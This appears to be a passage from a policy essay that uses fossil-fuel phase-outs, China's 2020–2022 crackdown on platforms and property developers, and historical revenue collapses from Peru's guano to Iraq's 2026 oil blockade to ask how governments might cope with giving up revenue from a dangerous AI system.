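Norway has some of the strongest domestic climate policies in the world. It has taxed carbon emissions from offshore platforms since 1991, and nearly all new cars sold there are electric, partly because the state gave up a great deal of car tax revenue to encourage them. These policies are compatible on paper with Norway's oil and gas production because national climate accounts record emissions in the country where people burn the fuel. Norway exports almost all of its oil and gas, so most of the resulting emissions appear in its customers' accounts.

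Norway saves most of its oil money in its fund, and its budget draws on the fund's expected return, so ending exploration would barely affect public spending for many years. In the withdrawal formula, Norway could replace nearly all of the lost revenue. A lack of replacement revenue therefore can't explain why Norway keeps exploring for oil.

Norway has other reasons to keep exploring for oil and gas. The state takes 78 percent of oil companies' profits in tax, so it would receive most of the gain from a new discovery, even though it doesn't need the money soon. The industry supports roughly 200,000 jobs, directly and indirectly, in a country of 5.6 million people. Norway also became the EU's largest gas supplier after Russia cut deliveries in 2022. Its continued exploration suggests that savings alone don't make governments willing to give up harmful revenue.

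### Colombia and Ecuador

Colombia attempted a harder phase-out than Denmark did. Oil and gas supplied about 9 percent of central government revenue on average between 2019 and 2023 and 31 percent of exports, according to slides from Universidad Sergio Arboleda (2025) that cite official statistics. President Gustavo Petro nevertheless stopped awarding new exploration contracts. In April 2026 his government hosted an international conference in Santa Marta on moving away from fossil fuels.

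His successor, Abelardo de la Espriella, took office in August 2026 and promised to revive the industry. The next month he announced that Colombia would "fully" reopen exploration, including fracking (MercoPress, *De la Espriella announces the reopening of oil exploration in Colombia*, 2026). Colombia has since left the coalition it helped found in Santa Marta.

The new government's main argument is energy security. Its environment minister blames Petro's restrictions on gas development for shortages that pushed some industries toward dirtier fuels, according to AsiaOne's *Coalition to move away from fossil fuels presses ahead without Colombia* (2026). Gas output fell by about 12 percent between 2024 and 2025, according to The Rio Times' *Colombia’s oil and gas numbers are falling and the risks are rising*. But a ban on new contracts can have caused little of that decline, because new fields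 take years to develop. Arena, Kolpakova and colleagues, in a study for the International Monetary Fund, note that even already discovered offshore gas would not reach the market until after 2030.

The oil industry emphasizes public revenue. Frank Pearl, who heads Colombia's oil and gas association, says the sector could earn the state an extra 695 trillion pesos by 2050 if it recovers and its projects go ahead (Realpe Iregui, 2026, *De aquí a 2050, el petróleo puede generar $695 billones adicionales*). That is about 29 trillion pesos a year, or between 5 and 6 percent of the 2025 national budget. Pearl's association has a stake in the estimate, and the projects may not happen.

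Colombia adopted Petro's ban despite a dependence of 9 percent, but the ban did not outlast his presidency. The American and Soviet restrictions on alcohol were similar in that respect. The reversal came before the ban could have cost the treasury much, because existing wells kept producing. The change of president therefore explains the timing better than a budget gap does.

In August 2023 about 59 percent of Ecuador's voters chose to stop oil production in a part of Yasuní National Park, in the Amazon, that supplied more than a tenth of the country's output. The constitutional court gave the government one year to comply. President Daniel Noboa had supported the ban as a candidate, but in January 2024 he suggested postponing it because the state needed money to fight drug gangs. When the deadline passed, the state oil company had barely begun to close the wells, and the government was planning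 to finish in 2029.

Noboa gave the state's need for money as a reason for the delay he suggested, which is unusually direct evidence of a fiscal motive. Closing more than 200 wells safely also takes time, so money was not the only cause.

### Who joins the phase-out alliance

Denmark and Costa Rica founded the Beyond Oil and Gas Alliance in 2021. Its core members commit to end new licensing for oil and gas. The first core members were Costa Rica, Denmark, France, Greenland, Ireland, Quebec, Sweden and Wales, with California, New Zealand and Portugal as associates, according to the Danish Ministry of Climate, Energy and Utilities' *At COP26, 11 National and Subnational Governments*. Costa Rica and Sweden produce no oil, and France produces about 1 percent of the oil it uses.

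No major oil producer joined the Beyond Oil and Gas Alliance at its launch, and neither did Britain, which hosted that year's climate summit (OE Digital's *'Beyond Oil' Alliance Lands Members, but No Support from Large Oil Producers*). A year later, during the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the alliance added the US state of Washington as a core member and Fiji and Chile as "friends", a looser category (TRENDS MENA's *Beyond Oil and Gas Alliance struggles to enlist new members*).

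Membership fits the fiscal explanation, because the governments that joined had little revenue at stake. But it fits the other explanations just as well, because a country without oil also has no oil workers to protect and no national oil company to lobby its ministers.

Of the members, New Zealand offers the clearest test of these explanations. It banned new offshore exploration in 2018 and lifted the ban in 2025, when gas was running short. Oil and gas royalties supplied well under 1 percent of government revenue, so fear of shortages must have mattered far more than the budget.

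### The talks in 2026

The 2023 agreement has no binding timetable. During the negotiations, the head of the oil exporters' organization OPEC urged its members, which have the most revenue at stake, to reject any text that targeted fossil fuels instead of emissions.

The Santa Marta conference in April 2026 was an attempt to make progress outside the UN process. According to IISD (2026), 57 countries attended, and 27 of them sent ministers, deputy ministers or ambassadors. The hosts deliberately asked for no binding commitments. Ireland and Tuvalu are taking over leadership, and a second conference should follow in July 2027.

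Brazil, which had presided over the previous UN summit, published a voluntary road map for the transition in November 2026. André Corrêa do Lago, the president of that summit, told delegates that the plan was "not a mandate" (Dunne, *Fossil-fuel roadmap presented at COP31*, 2026). Brazil produces oil itself and has not yet applied the plan at home, according to The Brazilian Report's *Brazil hands the world a manual for quitting fossil fuels* (2026).

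The 2026 UN climate summit, COP31, ended in Antalya, Turkey, on November 22 without an overall agreement. Ministers and envoys from 23 countries, including Denmark and Brazil, had asked to restore the phrase "transitioning away from fossil fuels" to the draft (Carbon Brief, *23 countries call for COP31 cover text*, 2026). The phrase was not restored, and the EU, Britain and several countries vulnerable to climate change rejected the text (Carbon Brief, *COP31*, 2026).

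Observers disagree about who was to blame for the collapse of the "Antalya pact" at COP31. The European Parliament's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) points to a small group of countries that blocked any language on fossil fuels. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU for insisting on such language and write that many developing countries would have accepted the text despite its weak promises of finance. Climate finance matters here because it could replace a poorer producer's fossil fuel revenue. Since the summit works by consensus, a few governments with a great deal to lose can stop an agreement that most others want.

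### Revenue against the other explanations

| Government | Share of public revenue from oil and gas | Policy on new exploration | Other pressures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | About 0.5 percent (2019) | No new licensing rounds since 2020; considering longer existing licenses | European gas supply; request from TotalEnergies |
| New Zealand | Well under 1 percent | Banned offshore in 2018, allowed again in 2025 | Gas shortage |
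| Colombia | About 9 percent of central government revenue (2019–2023) | Stopped under Petro, reopened in 2026 | 31 percent of exports; gas shortages; industry lobbying |
| Norway | About 30 percent | New licenses every year | Roughly 200,000 jobs; European gas supply |

Revenue seems to explain which governments volunteer to stop better than why governments break their promises. Among these four, only Denmark has kept its ban on new licensing rounds, and it had very little to lose. But gas shortages contributed to both reversals, and they gave New Zealand a reason that had almost nothing to do with its budget.

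Energy security can also be an argument for phase-out. The hosts of the Santa Marta conference cited fighting in the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for Gulf oil, as a reason to depend less on fossil fuels. Importers can reduce their risk by using less oil, and countries with reserves can also reduce it by drilling. The Danish minister put the extension's contribution to Europe's supply security at 1 percent, which is too little to justify the extension on its own.

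Lost exports may matter more than lost government revenue in Colombia. A government can replace the revenue with a new domestic tax, but a tax does not earn the foreign currency that pays for imports and foreign debt. South Korea would face the same difficulty if a halt to data-center construction cut its chip exports.

Lobbying is the explanation whose influence is hardest to separate from that of revenue, because many governments own the company that lobbies them. Shah (2026) writes in *COP31* that national oil companies are deeply embedded in their countries' economies and political systems. De la Espriella announced the return of exploration at the swearing-in of a new president for Ecopetrol, the state-controlled oil company and Colombia's largest firm. If the US government owned part of OpenAI, it would be similarly hard to tell whether the company was persuading the government or the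 government was protecting its own investment.

### A slow danger

Fossil fuels are the closest modern case of a known danger that also provides public revenue. Nearly every government accepts that burning them is harmful, and the governments that profit from them can limit production. Much of the harm falls on people in other countries, as it did with opium and might with an AI system.

A government acting alone can do less about climate change than it might in an AI emergency. The ministry estimates that the Danish extension would add at most about 750,000 tons of greenhouse gases a year, against world emissions of more than 50 billion tons. Since a small producer can avoid so little damage on its own, even a government that gave its budget no extra weight might keep drilling, especially if it expected other producers to replace its oil. With a dangerous AI system, one government's decision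 might prevent the whole disaster, so a similar delay would be much harder to defend.

The politicians also face different risks. A minister who extends a gas license to 2050 will probably have retired before anyone can judge the result, while one who leaves a dangerous AI system running for two more weeks might be held responsible within the month. Governments may therefore hesitate for less time in an AI emergency than their slow retreat from oil suggests.

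Most phase-out promises don't affect existing production. Banning new oil licenses is like banning the training of new AI models, while withdrawing models already in use would be like closing wells that are already pumping. Ecuador's voters ordered something close to such a closure. The court allowed one year for it, but the government planned to take about six.

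## China's crackdown on its platform companies, 2020–2022

Chinese officials can act much faster than Ecuador's did over its oil wells. In July 2021 they took only a few days to have Didi, China's biggest ride-hailing service, removed from app stores. The crackdown on Didi and other internet companies, which began in late 2020, cost shareholders more than $1 trillion. Those companies paid only a small part of China's taxes, so the crackdown shows more about the government's willingness to accept economic losses than about its willingness to lose revenue. The limits that China placed on property developers' debt in 2020 are a harder test of whether a government will give up revenue, because local governments relied partly on selling land to those developers.

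### From Ant to the tutoring ban

Ant Group, an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba, ran the payment service Alipay and arranged loans for its users. In late October 2020, as Ant prepared to raise some $37 billion in the largest stock-market debut on record, Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, attacked China's financial regulators in a speech. On November 3, two days before trading was due to start, regulators halted the sale. Alibaba's market value dropped from $840 billion to about $753 billion, Fortune (2020) reported.

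The market regulator opened an antitrust investigation into Alibaba in December 2020 and fined it 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) in April 2021. The fine was 4 percent of the company's 2019 sales in China, according to the penalty notice translated in Pekingnology's *Beijing's anti-monopoly findings on Alibaba*. Ant paid no fine at that stage, but it had to accept a restructuring that would make it much more like a bank. The investment firm Fidelity estimated that this would cut Ant's value roughly in half, by about $150 billion, according to TechNode (2021).

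Didi listed in New York on June 30, 2021, and raised $4.4 billion. Months earlier, China's cybersecurity regulator had encouraged it to delay the listing and check its network security, to keep sensitive data from American regulators, Fortune (2021) reported. Days after the listing, officials barred Didi from signing up new users and then ordered app stores to drop it. Existing users could keep using the app, so in the terms used for AI systems it was curbed rather than withdrawn. Didi's daily users still fell by 30 percent, according to The Wire China. In July 2022 regulators fined the company $1.2 billion.

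Also in July 2021, the government banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects and during holidays. Shares in TAL, a large tutoring company, fell 71 percent in a day, according to Bloomberg's *Why China Is Cracking Down on Its Technology Giants*. New Oriental, the largest provider of private education, lost $7.4 billion in market value within weeks. Its founder, Yu Minhong, wrote in January 2022 that the company had dismissed 60,000 people.

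The Jakarta Post (2021) reported that Alibaba's American shares had lost more than $400 billion in value by September 2021. Two years later the combined loss for Alibaba and Ant was about $850 billion, according to Asia Business Daily's *Alibaba Suffers $850 Billion Valuation Loss Amid China's Crackdown on Big Tech*. Regulation caused only part of this loss, since Alibaba was also losing customers to newer rivals and China's economy was slowing.

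### Why the government acted

Financial risk is the strongest explanation for the halt to Ant's listing. Investors were about to value Ant at 31 times its forecast profit for 2021, while China's biggest state bank traded at six times earnings, according to Fortune (2020). Investors valued Ant as a technology company, but much of its business was lending, and banks supplied nearly all the money for the loans. On a loan of 10,000 yuan, Ant might put in 200 yuan of its own and collect a fee for arranging the whole loan. If the borrower defaulted, the banks would bear almost all the loss, so Ant could profit from arranging loans that a careful bank would refuse.

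But regulators had known this for years and had already approved the listing when Ma gave his speech. The timing suggests that they, or the leaders above them, also objected to his public criticism. Alibaba, Tencent and Ant were together worth nearly $2 trillion in 2020, far more than the largest state-owned companies. Bloomberg notes that the Communist Party was increasingly worried about the influence of internet companies.

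Concern about data security fits the Didi case well, because the regulator had raised it before the listing. Concern about inequality fits the tutoring ban, which the government adopted as the cost of raising children rose sharply, and an order that food-delivery companies guarantee their workers at least the local minimum income. "Common prosperity", President Xi Jinping's phrase for reducing inequality, appeared 65 times in his speeches and meetings in the first eight months of 2021, compared with 30 in all of 2020 (Fortune, 2021). This increase came too late to explain the action against Ant.

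Regulators had been lenient with the platforms for years, then turned strict within months. In *Agility Over Stability*, the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang (2022) argues that Chinese policy swings sharply because a few top leaders hold most of the power and are chronically short of information. Some commentators suspected political infighting, but Zhang puts more weight on this hierarchy, according to the HKU Bulletin (2022).

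### How much tax was at stake

Alibaba and Ant paid 51.6 billion yuan in tax in 2018, more than any other Chinese internet business (Xu, 2019, *Alibaba, Ant Financial Paid USD7.7 Billion in Taxes Last Year*). That was roughly 0.3 percent of the approximately 15 trillion yuan China collected in taxes each year. Ten internet companies that each paid as much as Alibaba and Ant combined would have supplied a little over 3 percent. The government stood to lose only part of that in the crackdown, because the platforms stayed open and kept paying taxes.

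The fall in share prices also did little direct harm to the budget, because China collected little tax on gains from shares and foreigners owned many of the shares in Alibaba and Didi. In California, a fall of that size would cut income tax receipts within months.

Even cities with many internet companies seem to have lost little revenue. Didi and Meituan, a food-delivery company that regulators also investigated, both have their headquarters in Beijing. The city's ordinary revenue fell by 3.7 percent in 2022, and the Beijing Municipal Finance Bureau's *关于北京市2022年预算执行情况和2023年预算的报告* (2023) attributes the fall mainly to tax refunds that the national government ordered. Without the refunds, revenue would have grown by 2.6 percent, and revenue from information services grew by more than 10 percent. That category includes many companies that the crackdown did not affect, so some platforms may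 still have paid less.

Hangzhou, where Alibaba and Ant are based, had more to lose. If the two companies had paid all their tax there and the city had kept half, they would have supplied about a seventh of the city's own budget revenue, which was about 180 billion yuan in 2018. That is close to South Korea's current dependence on AI revenue. The true share was lower, because both also paid tax elsewhere.

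Local officials had been close to the company. Hangzhou's party chief, Zhou Jiangyong, gave Ma an award in 2019 for his contribution to the city, according to China Digital Times. Hangzhou signed a cooperation agreement with Ant in October 2020, weeks before the halt. But local officials did not openly resist once central government policy changed. Zhejiang, the province around Hangzhou, was the first to issue guidelines on complying with competition law, the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, reported in 2021. In August 2021, anti-corruption investigators opened a case against Zhou. Other officials then had good reason not to defend Alibaba publicly, however much tax it paid.

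### The easing

Hangzhou's economy grew by only 1.5 percent in 2022, according to Huanqiu's *2022年杭州GDP超1.87万亿元 居民人均收入破7万元* (2023). That December, Zhejiang's leaders visited Alibaba's headquarters and urged the company to play a prominent role in development. In January 2023 the city signed a cooperation agreement with Alibaba, and Zhou's successor called its contribution "irreplaceable", as Caixin's *Alibaba Signs Cooperation Agreement With Hangzhou Government* (2023) reported.

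Central financial regulators were by then also signaling that the campaign was nearly over, according to China Banking News. So Hangzhou's dependence may have made its officials more eager to end the crackdown, but they showed it only when Beijing allowed them to. A fine of nearly $1 billion on Ant in July 2023 largely ended the campaign.

In February 2025 Xi invited leading private entrepreneurs, including Ma, to a meeting in Beijing and promised them support. A law to promote the private sector took effect that May. Regulation continued, but its aim changed. Caixin (2026) reported that from October 2025 officials tested a list of 49 prohibited practices on hotel and restaurant platforms, as part of an effort to end price wars that were hurting the rest of the economy.

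Zhang thinks the crackdown achieved very little. In the Project Syndicate interview *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, she says it entrenched the dominant companies and badly damaged investors' confidence. The government eased the crackdown as growth weakened, which fits Olson's argument that a ruler who taxes a whole economy wants it to prosper. But China also had strict pandemic controls until December 2022, which probably slowed growth that year more than the crackdown did.

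### The limits on property developers' debt

Local governments in China sell companies the right to use land for a fixed period. The money is mostly rent, although governments have to spend much of it on compensating residents and preparing sites. Sales raised 8.7 trillion yuan in 2021. Local governments' ordinary revenue that year was about 11.1 trillion yuan, according to the NPC Financial and Economic Committee (2022), which reviews the budget for China's legislature. Land supplied 44 percent of the money they raised themselves, or about 31 percent if transfers from the central government are included. Norway gets a similar share of its revenue from oil.

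In 2020 the central government capped property developers' debt relative to their assets, equity and cash. The caps were known as the "three red lines". A developer that met all three could increase its debt by up to 15 percent a year, and one that broke all three could not increase it at all.

Many developers had been borrowing to buy land years before they built on it. Without new loans they stopped bidding, and some ran out of cash to finish homes that buyers had already paid for. Other buyers then held back, so developers earned less from sales and many defaulted. Land revenue has fallen every year since 2021, according to finance ministry data reported in *Chinese Local Gov'ts Log Double-Digit Drop in Income From Land Sales* (Chen, 2026) and, for 2026, in *财政部：今年1—10月全国一般公共预算收入195671亿元* (CCTV News, 2026).

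| Period | Land revenue (trillion yuan) | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 8.7 | Peak |
| 2022 | 6.7 | −23 percent |
| 2023 | 5.8 | −13.2 percent |
| 2024 | 4.9 | −16 percent |
| 2025 | 4.15 | −14.7 percent |
| January–October 2026 | 1.85 | −25.8 percent |

By 2025 the annual loss was about 4.5 trillion yuan, nearly 90 times what Alibaba and Ant paid in tax in 2018. The caps did not cause all of it. Luo Zhiheng, an economist at Yuekai Securities whom Chen quotes, points to a shift from a general housing shortage to oversupply in many places, which would have hurt land sales eventually even without the caps.

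Other revenue has replaced only part of the lost land revenue. In the first ten months of 2026, local governments' ordinary revenue rose by about 300 billion yuan from a year earlier, while land revenue fell by about 640 billion. Some of the new money came from demand for AI computing and memory chips, which helped corporate tax receipts rise by 5.9 percent over the same months, according to Chen (2026), in *逼近20万亿元！详解前10月全国财政数据*.

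The government retreated from the caps gradually. At least three developers stopped reporting their debt ratios to regulators around 2023, The Edge Singapore reported. In January 2026 a newspaper run by the housing ministry wrote that the policy had basically ended, according to The Star's *China reportedly drops rules that sparked property crisis, developer shares surge* (2026). That month officials also allowed banks to extend some developers' loans by up to five years, Reuters (2026) reported. But risky developers still have to report their debts and banks remain reluctant to lend, according to an analyst in MNI's *China’s Property Market To Continue Decline Over 2026*.

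### Strength or a delayed cost

China's leaders may be able to accept large economic losses when they see a threat to their control. They let some of the country's most valuable companies lose hundreds of billions of dollars in market value, and they capped developers' debt even though local governments relied heavily on land sales for revenue. No court or election constrained them, and they could punish local officials who objected.

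It is less clear that central officials knowingly accepted the loss of land revenue. They meant the caps to slow borrowing, not to halve land sales, and Zhang's point about poorly informed leaders applies here too. Local governments also lost the money, while the central government set the caps. British ministers were in much the same position when they cut India's opium exports. Central officials might have been more cautious if their own government had depended on land for 44 percent of its revenue.

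The retreat from the caps could instead mean that losing land revenue did constrain the government, but only after some years. The timing fits, since enforcement weakened around 2023, when land revenue had already fallen by about a third from its peak. But officials had other reasons to retreat. Property had once accounted for a quarter of the economy, families were waiting for unfinished homes, and banks held the developers' debts. Even a government that did not depend on land revenue would probably have eased the caps. The fiscal explanation is weaker still for the platforms, because so little tax was at stake.

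A decision in August 2026 also counts against the idea that lost revenue now determines property policy. With land sales down by about a quarter, the government moved to end the 30-year-old system in which developers collect buyers' money long before they finish the homes. The change protects buyers but leaves developers with less cash for land. In September, only one of three interested developers came to a Beijing auction ready to bid on a site worth at least $1 billion, and officials canceled the sale, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *إصلاح الإسكان في الصين يفاقم أزمة إيرادات مبيعات الأراضي* (2026).

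## What happens when a state's main revenue suddenly stops

China's local governments lost their land revenue over several years and still received transfers from Beijing. A government that chose to withdraw a major AI system could lose much of its AI revenue within months. The tsar's government gave up a major source of revenue by choice when it banned vodka, but few others have, so most of the evidence comes from states that lost their income to a price crash, a rival technology or a war. Many of them coped. The ruinous cases mostly involved governments that had saved little, owed a lot and put off adjusting to a lasting loss.

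### Price crashes and political survival

Oil fell from $36.87 a barrel in 1980 to $27.18 in 1985, then hovered below $20 until Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. In *Pathways to instability*, Vlaskamp compared how 29 oil-rich countries fared during the slump. He answered a set of yes-or-no questions about each country, such as whether its politics became unstable, and looked for combinations of answers that the unstable countries shared. Instability could mean a coup, mass protests or frequent changes of government.

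Every unstable country in Vlaskamp's comparison earned little from oil per person yet depended heavily on oil exports. Each also had extensive public services, considerable political freedom, or rulers who bought loyalty with jobs and favors. Oil income per person matters because it determines how much is left after a crash. If the price halves, a state that earned $15,000 per citizen from oil still has $7,500 for pensions and police, while one that earned $500 has $250. Vlaskamp's method can identify such patterns but cannot measure how much more likely instability becomes. He also left out wars and foreign support to keep the comparison manageable.

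South Korea and California don't fit this profile, since both are rich and neither depends on AI for most of its revenue. A crash in AI revenue would hurt their budgets badly, but the 1980s give little reason to expect it to bring down their political systems.

In *Resource windfalls, political regimes*, Caselli found that changes in export prices had no effect on democracies or firmly entrenched dictatorships, but did affect less secure dictatorships, which became more autocratic when revenue rose. Saudi Arabia, for example, has been very stable, while Nigeria has had nine successful coups since independence.

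Dictators who lose oil money may face more danger from rival autocrats than from democrats. Wright, Frantz and Geddes (2013) found that higher oil income lowers the risk that another autocratic group will seize power, perhaps because it pays for a larger military budget. They found no sign that oil income prevents democratization, which conflicts with Andersen and Ross's results for the years after 1980.

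Governments can also lose money that another state controls. During the 1970s oil boom, producers sent large sums to poorer countries. After those transfers ended, some recipients eventually became democracies and others remained violent autocracies (Ahmed, Schwab and Werker, 2020, *The Political Transfer Problem*).

### Spending cuts, default and unrest

In a democracy, leaders are more likely to worry about strikes and protests than about a coup. Ponticelli and Voth, in *Austerity and anarchy*, counted riots, demonstrations, general strikes, assassinations and attempted revolutions in 24 European countries from 1919 to 2008. The average country had fewer than 1.4 such events in years when government spending rose, 2.7 when spending was cut by more than 3 percent of GDP, and about four when it was cut by 5 percent or more. Moderate cuts made no difference, and tax increases had small, statistically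 insignificant effects.

A recession could cause both the cuts and the riots. Ponticelli and Voth therefore predicted each country's cuts from its neighbors' earlier budget decisions, on the theory that governments learn from nearby countries. Unrest still rose with the predicted cuts, but only in democracies. Once they controlled for growth and other factors, the effect was modest: an extra cut of 2.5 percent of GDP went with 0.16 more unrest events a year per 10 million people, compared with an average of 0.72.

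In the main example of the withdrawal formula, a country with a national income of $300 billion had an unfilled gap of $15 billion. Closing it with spending cuts alone would take 5 percent of national income, the level at which European countries had about four incidents of unrest a year. Raising taxes would be safer, if the government still had taxes it could raise. Ponticelli and Voth also cite research finding that governments typically don't lose votes after austerity, so ministers may fear unrest more than its effect on the next election justifies.

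Default seems to hurt politicians more. Eduardo Borensztein and Ugo Panizza found that ruling parties lost an average of 16 percentage points of the vote after a default. In half of the cases, the head of government changed that year or the next, about twice the normal rate. But many defaults come during deep recessions, when ruling parties would have lost votes anyway. Autocrats have more ways to protect themselves. In a dissertation on financial crises, Pavlova found that the danger to a regime varies with the type of crisis and that the regime's response can prolong its rule.

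### Peru's guano

In the mid-nineteenth century Peru's government depended on guano, dried seabird droppings that European farmers bought as fertilizer. The state owned the deposits, and in 1854, with guano money coming in, it abolished the head tax on Indigenous people, which had been one of its main taxes. By about 1870 guano supplied roughly three quarters of its revenue.

Peru then borrowed against future sales. Two large loans, in 1870 and 1872, took its foreign debt above £30 million, and payments on that debt soon absorbed nearly all the guano income. The best deposits were running out, and buyers were switching to other fertilizers. Lenders lost confidence before the guano was gone, and Peru defaulted in 1876. Three years later it went to war with Chile and lost its nitrate province, the most obvious source of replacement revenue. It settled with its bondholders only at the end of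 the 1880s, by giving them control of the state railroads for 66 years.

### Chile's nitrate

The conquered province helped make Chile rich. Export taxes on nitrate, an ingredient of fertilizer and explosives, supplied about half of Chile's public revenue in the decades before World War I. In 1913 the German company BASF opened the first factory to make ammonia on a large scale from nitrogen in the air. Chile's share of the world's nitrogen supply fell from roughly two thirds in 1910 to about a tenth by 1930.

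Chile had more than a decade to prepare. It introduced an income tax in 1924, and copper was becoming another source of revenue, but the government also borrowed heavily from American banks in the later 1920s. The Depression cut the value of Chile's exports by more than 80 percent between 1929 and 1932. The government suspended payments on its foreign debt in July 1931, and President Carlos Ibáñez resigned that month amid protests.

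Several short-lived governments followed Ibáñez's fall, including a socialist republic that military officers helped to proclaim. By the end of 1932 Chile had an elected president again, and constitutional government lasted until 1973. The Depression probably did more than synthetic nitrogen to bring Ibáñez down, but nitrate revenue would not have recovered even in an economic boom.

### Algeria after 1986

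Algeria earned nearly all of its foreign currency from oil and gas, and those earnings fell by about 40 percent in 1986. The ruling party, the only legal one, cut imports and investment. It kept borrowing abroad instead of asking lenders to reschedule its debt, and by 1988 debt payments took around three quarters of export earnings. Basic goods ran short. That October young people rioted in Algiers and other cities, and soldiers shot at them. The official death toll was 159, while other estimates reached about 500.

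The government responded by legalizing rival parties. An Islamist party won the first round of the parliamentary election in December 1991, and the army canceled the second. The civil war that followed killed perhaps 150,000 people. After the crash, the state could no longer supply jobs and cheap goods as it had, but the crash alone cannot explain the war, because the army's decision came more than five years later.

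### Venezuela after 2014

Oil supplied about 95 percent of Venezuela's export earnings when prices fell from above $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to below $30 in early 2016. The government had borrowed heavily during the boom and had almost nothing in its stabilization fund. It cut imports by about three quarters so that it could keep paying most foreign bondholders until late 2017, while the central bank printed money to cover the budget deficit. Between 2013 and 2021 the economy shrank by more than two thirds, and more than seven million people left the country.

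Other oil exporters faced the same prices without a comparable collapse. Venezuela also had price controls, which had already caused shortages, and a state oil company short of money and skilled staff. Its oil output dropped from about 2.4 million barrels a day in 2015 to about 500,000 in 2020, so revenue stayed low after prices recovered. American financial sanctions in 2017 and oil sanctions in 2019 made this worse, although the economy had shrunk by about a third before the 2017 sanctions. Despite the collapse, President Nicolás Maduro still held power more than a decade after oil prices fell.

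### Iraq, Kuwait and Bahrain in 2026

The closest recent parallel to a sudden withdrawal of AI revenue began in late February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran and Iran blocked the Strait of Hormuz. Iraq gets about 90 percent of its federal revenue from oil, nearly all of which leaves through the strait. According to *Buying Time*, an analysis from the American University of Iraq in Sulaimani, monthly oil revenue fell from nearly $6.8 billion in February to about $900 million in May. The government lost nearly four fifths of its normal revenue. Salaries, pensions and welfare alone had averaged $5.5 billion a month in 2025.

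Baghdad assumed the stoppage would be short. It borrowed at home, postponed construction projects and delayed paying its bills, as it had when oil prices fell in 2014 and 2020. AUIS concludes that this may have been the most rational option, although none of the measures reduced Iraq's dependence on oil.

After about five months, Iraq's government could no longer pay everyone on time. Mahmoud (2026) reported in *Iraq struggles with July salary payments* that many public employees had not received their July salaries by early August. About two thirds of working-age Iraqis rely on the state for their livelihoods, according to the German broadcaster DW. Politicians urged Iran-aligned factions to press Tehran to let Iraqi oil through, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iraq’s Government Admits Difficulty Paying Salaries on Time* (2026).

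Iraq's oil exports were back to about 3.5 million barrels a day in October, according to Al-Monitor's *Iraq has reached understandings with US to allow oil exports through Hormuz* (2026). Iraq's foreign minister put the country's losses from the war and the disruption at $60 billion, more than seven months of the government's total revenue in 2025.

Kuwait is at least as dependent as Iraq. It gets more than 90 percent of its revenue from oil and has no pipeline around the Strait of Hormuz (Hürriyet Daily News, *'No substitute': Kuwait's future tied to Hormuz Strait fate*). In October the IMF forecast that Kuwait's economy would shrink by 16.7 percent in 2026 and Iraq's by 16 percent (EconoTimes, *IMF Forecasts Double-Digit 2026 GDP Contractions in Four Oil Exporters*, 2026). But investors were still buying Kuwait's bonds during the war, and by August its non-oil activity was growing again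 (MEED, *Kuwait shows tentative signs of economic development*, 2026).

Bahrain has had less room. Its public debt is 162.8 percent of GDP, and in October investors demanded a yield of about 9 percent on its dollar bonds due in 2028, according to AGSI's *Bahrain’s Familiar Economic Predicament* (2026). But its rich neighbors have helped. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates lent it $10 billion without interest in 2018, and in April 2026 the Emirati central bank agreed to a $5.4 billion currency swap, which gives Bahrain access to foreign currency in exchange for its own. AGSI expects more help, perhaps with stricter conditions.

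### What separated survivable collapses from ruinous ones

| Case | Nature of the loss | Savings and credit | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peru, 1870s | Permanent | Debt above £30 million, then no new loans | Default, and loss of the railroads |
| Chile, 1931 | Permanent for nitrate | Heavy debt to American banks | Default; elected government restored by the end of 1932 |
| Algeria, 1986 | Long price slump | Debt payments took three quarters of export earnings | Riots, reform, then civil war |
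| Venezuela, 2014 | Price slump, then falling output | Heavy debt, almost no savings | Default, hyperinflation, mass emigration |
| Iraq, 2026 | Interrupted exports, back to their prewar volume by October | Domestic loans, late payments | Late salaries |
| Kuwait, 2026 | Interrupted exports | Large savings and access to loans | Deep recession, but continued borrowing |

Kuwait and Iraq offer the cleanest comparison because the same blockade hit two governments with similar dependence on oil. Savings and credit are the most likely reasons they fared differently, although Kuwait also earns far more oil money per person, which Vlaskamp found protective in the 1980s. Kuwait had relied on savings before, during the Iraqi occupation of 1990. The largest state funds in Kuwait, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates hold more than $3.6 trillion, about 150 percent of the Gulf's annual GDP,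 according to Semafor's *In the Iran war, the Gulf’s shock absorber is still oil*. Tim Callen, a former IMF official, told Semafor that such buffers help unless the conflict lasts a long time.

Other taxes seem to matter less in the first months than later. Kuwait collects very little tax and could still pay its bills. Saudi Arabia needed seven weeks to raise its VAT in 2020, even with the system in place. Over several years, the lack of other taxes can be decisive. Peru had given up its head tax and lost its nitrate, so it had little to offer its lenders when its guano income shrank.

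The expected length of the loss affects everything else, because lenders cover a short gap far more readily than a permanent one. Governments tend to hope the gap will be short. Baghdad may have been right in 2026, but Algeria's rulers kept borrowing as though prices would soon recover, and prices did not.

### A pause and a permanent withdrawal

Iraq lost nearly four fifths of its revenue, and about five months passed before it missed salaries on a large scale. A government that got a quarter of its budget from AI would lose a share less than a third the size of Iraq's, even if all its AI revenue stopped. It could probably cover a pause of several months with ordinary borrowing and some late payments, as long as lenders believed the money would come back.

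That belief would be hard to create. A government that had switched off a system because it might be dangerous could not honestly promise a date for switching it on again. It could still publish the tests the system would have to pass and name the taxes it would raise if the suspension lasted more than, say, six months. Lenders would then know how they would be repaid whether or not the system came back.

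After a permanent withdrawal, a government needs to cut spending gradually as well as borrow. Suppose it loses revenue worth 6 percent of GDP a year. Cutting that much at once would exceed the level at which Ponticelli and Voth found about four outbreaks of unrest a year. Cutting 2 percent of GDP in each of three years would keep each step in the range where they found no increase in unrest. The government would have to borrow 4 percent of GDP in the first year and 2 percent in the second, for a total of 6 percent before interest. Most rich countries could borrow that much at an affordable rate, but Bahrain would struggle to.

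Leaders who withdrew an AI system would face a difficulty that Iraq's ministers did not, because unpaid workers would blame their own government, which could restore the revenue with another order. Iraqi ministers could blame the blockade for unpaid salaries, and people who wanted the money back had to appeal to Tehran.

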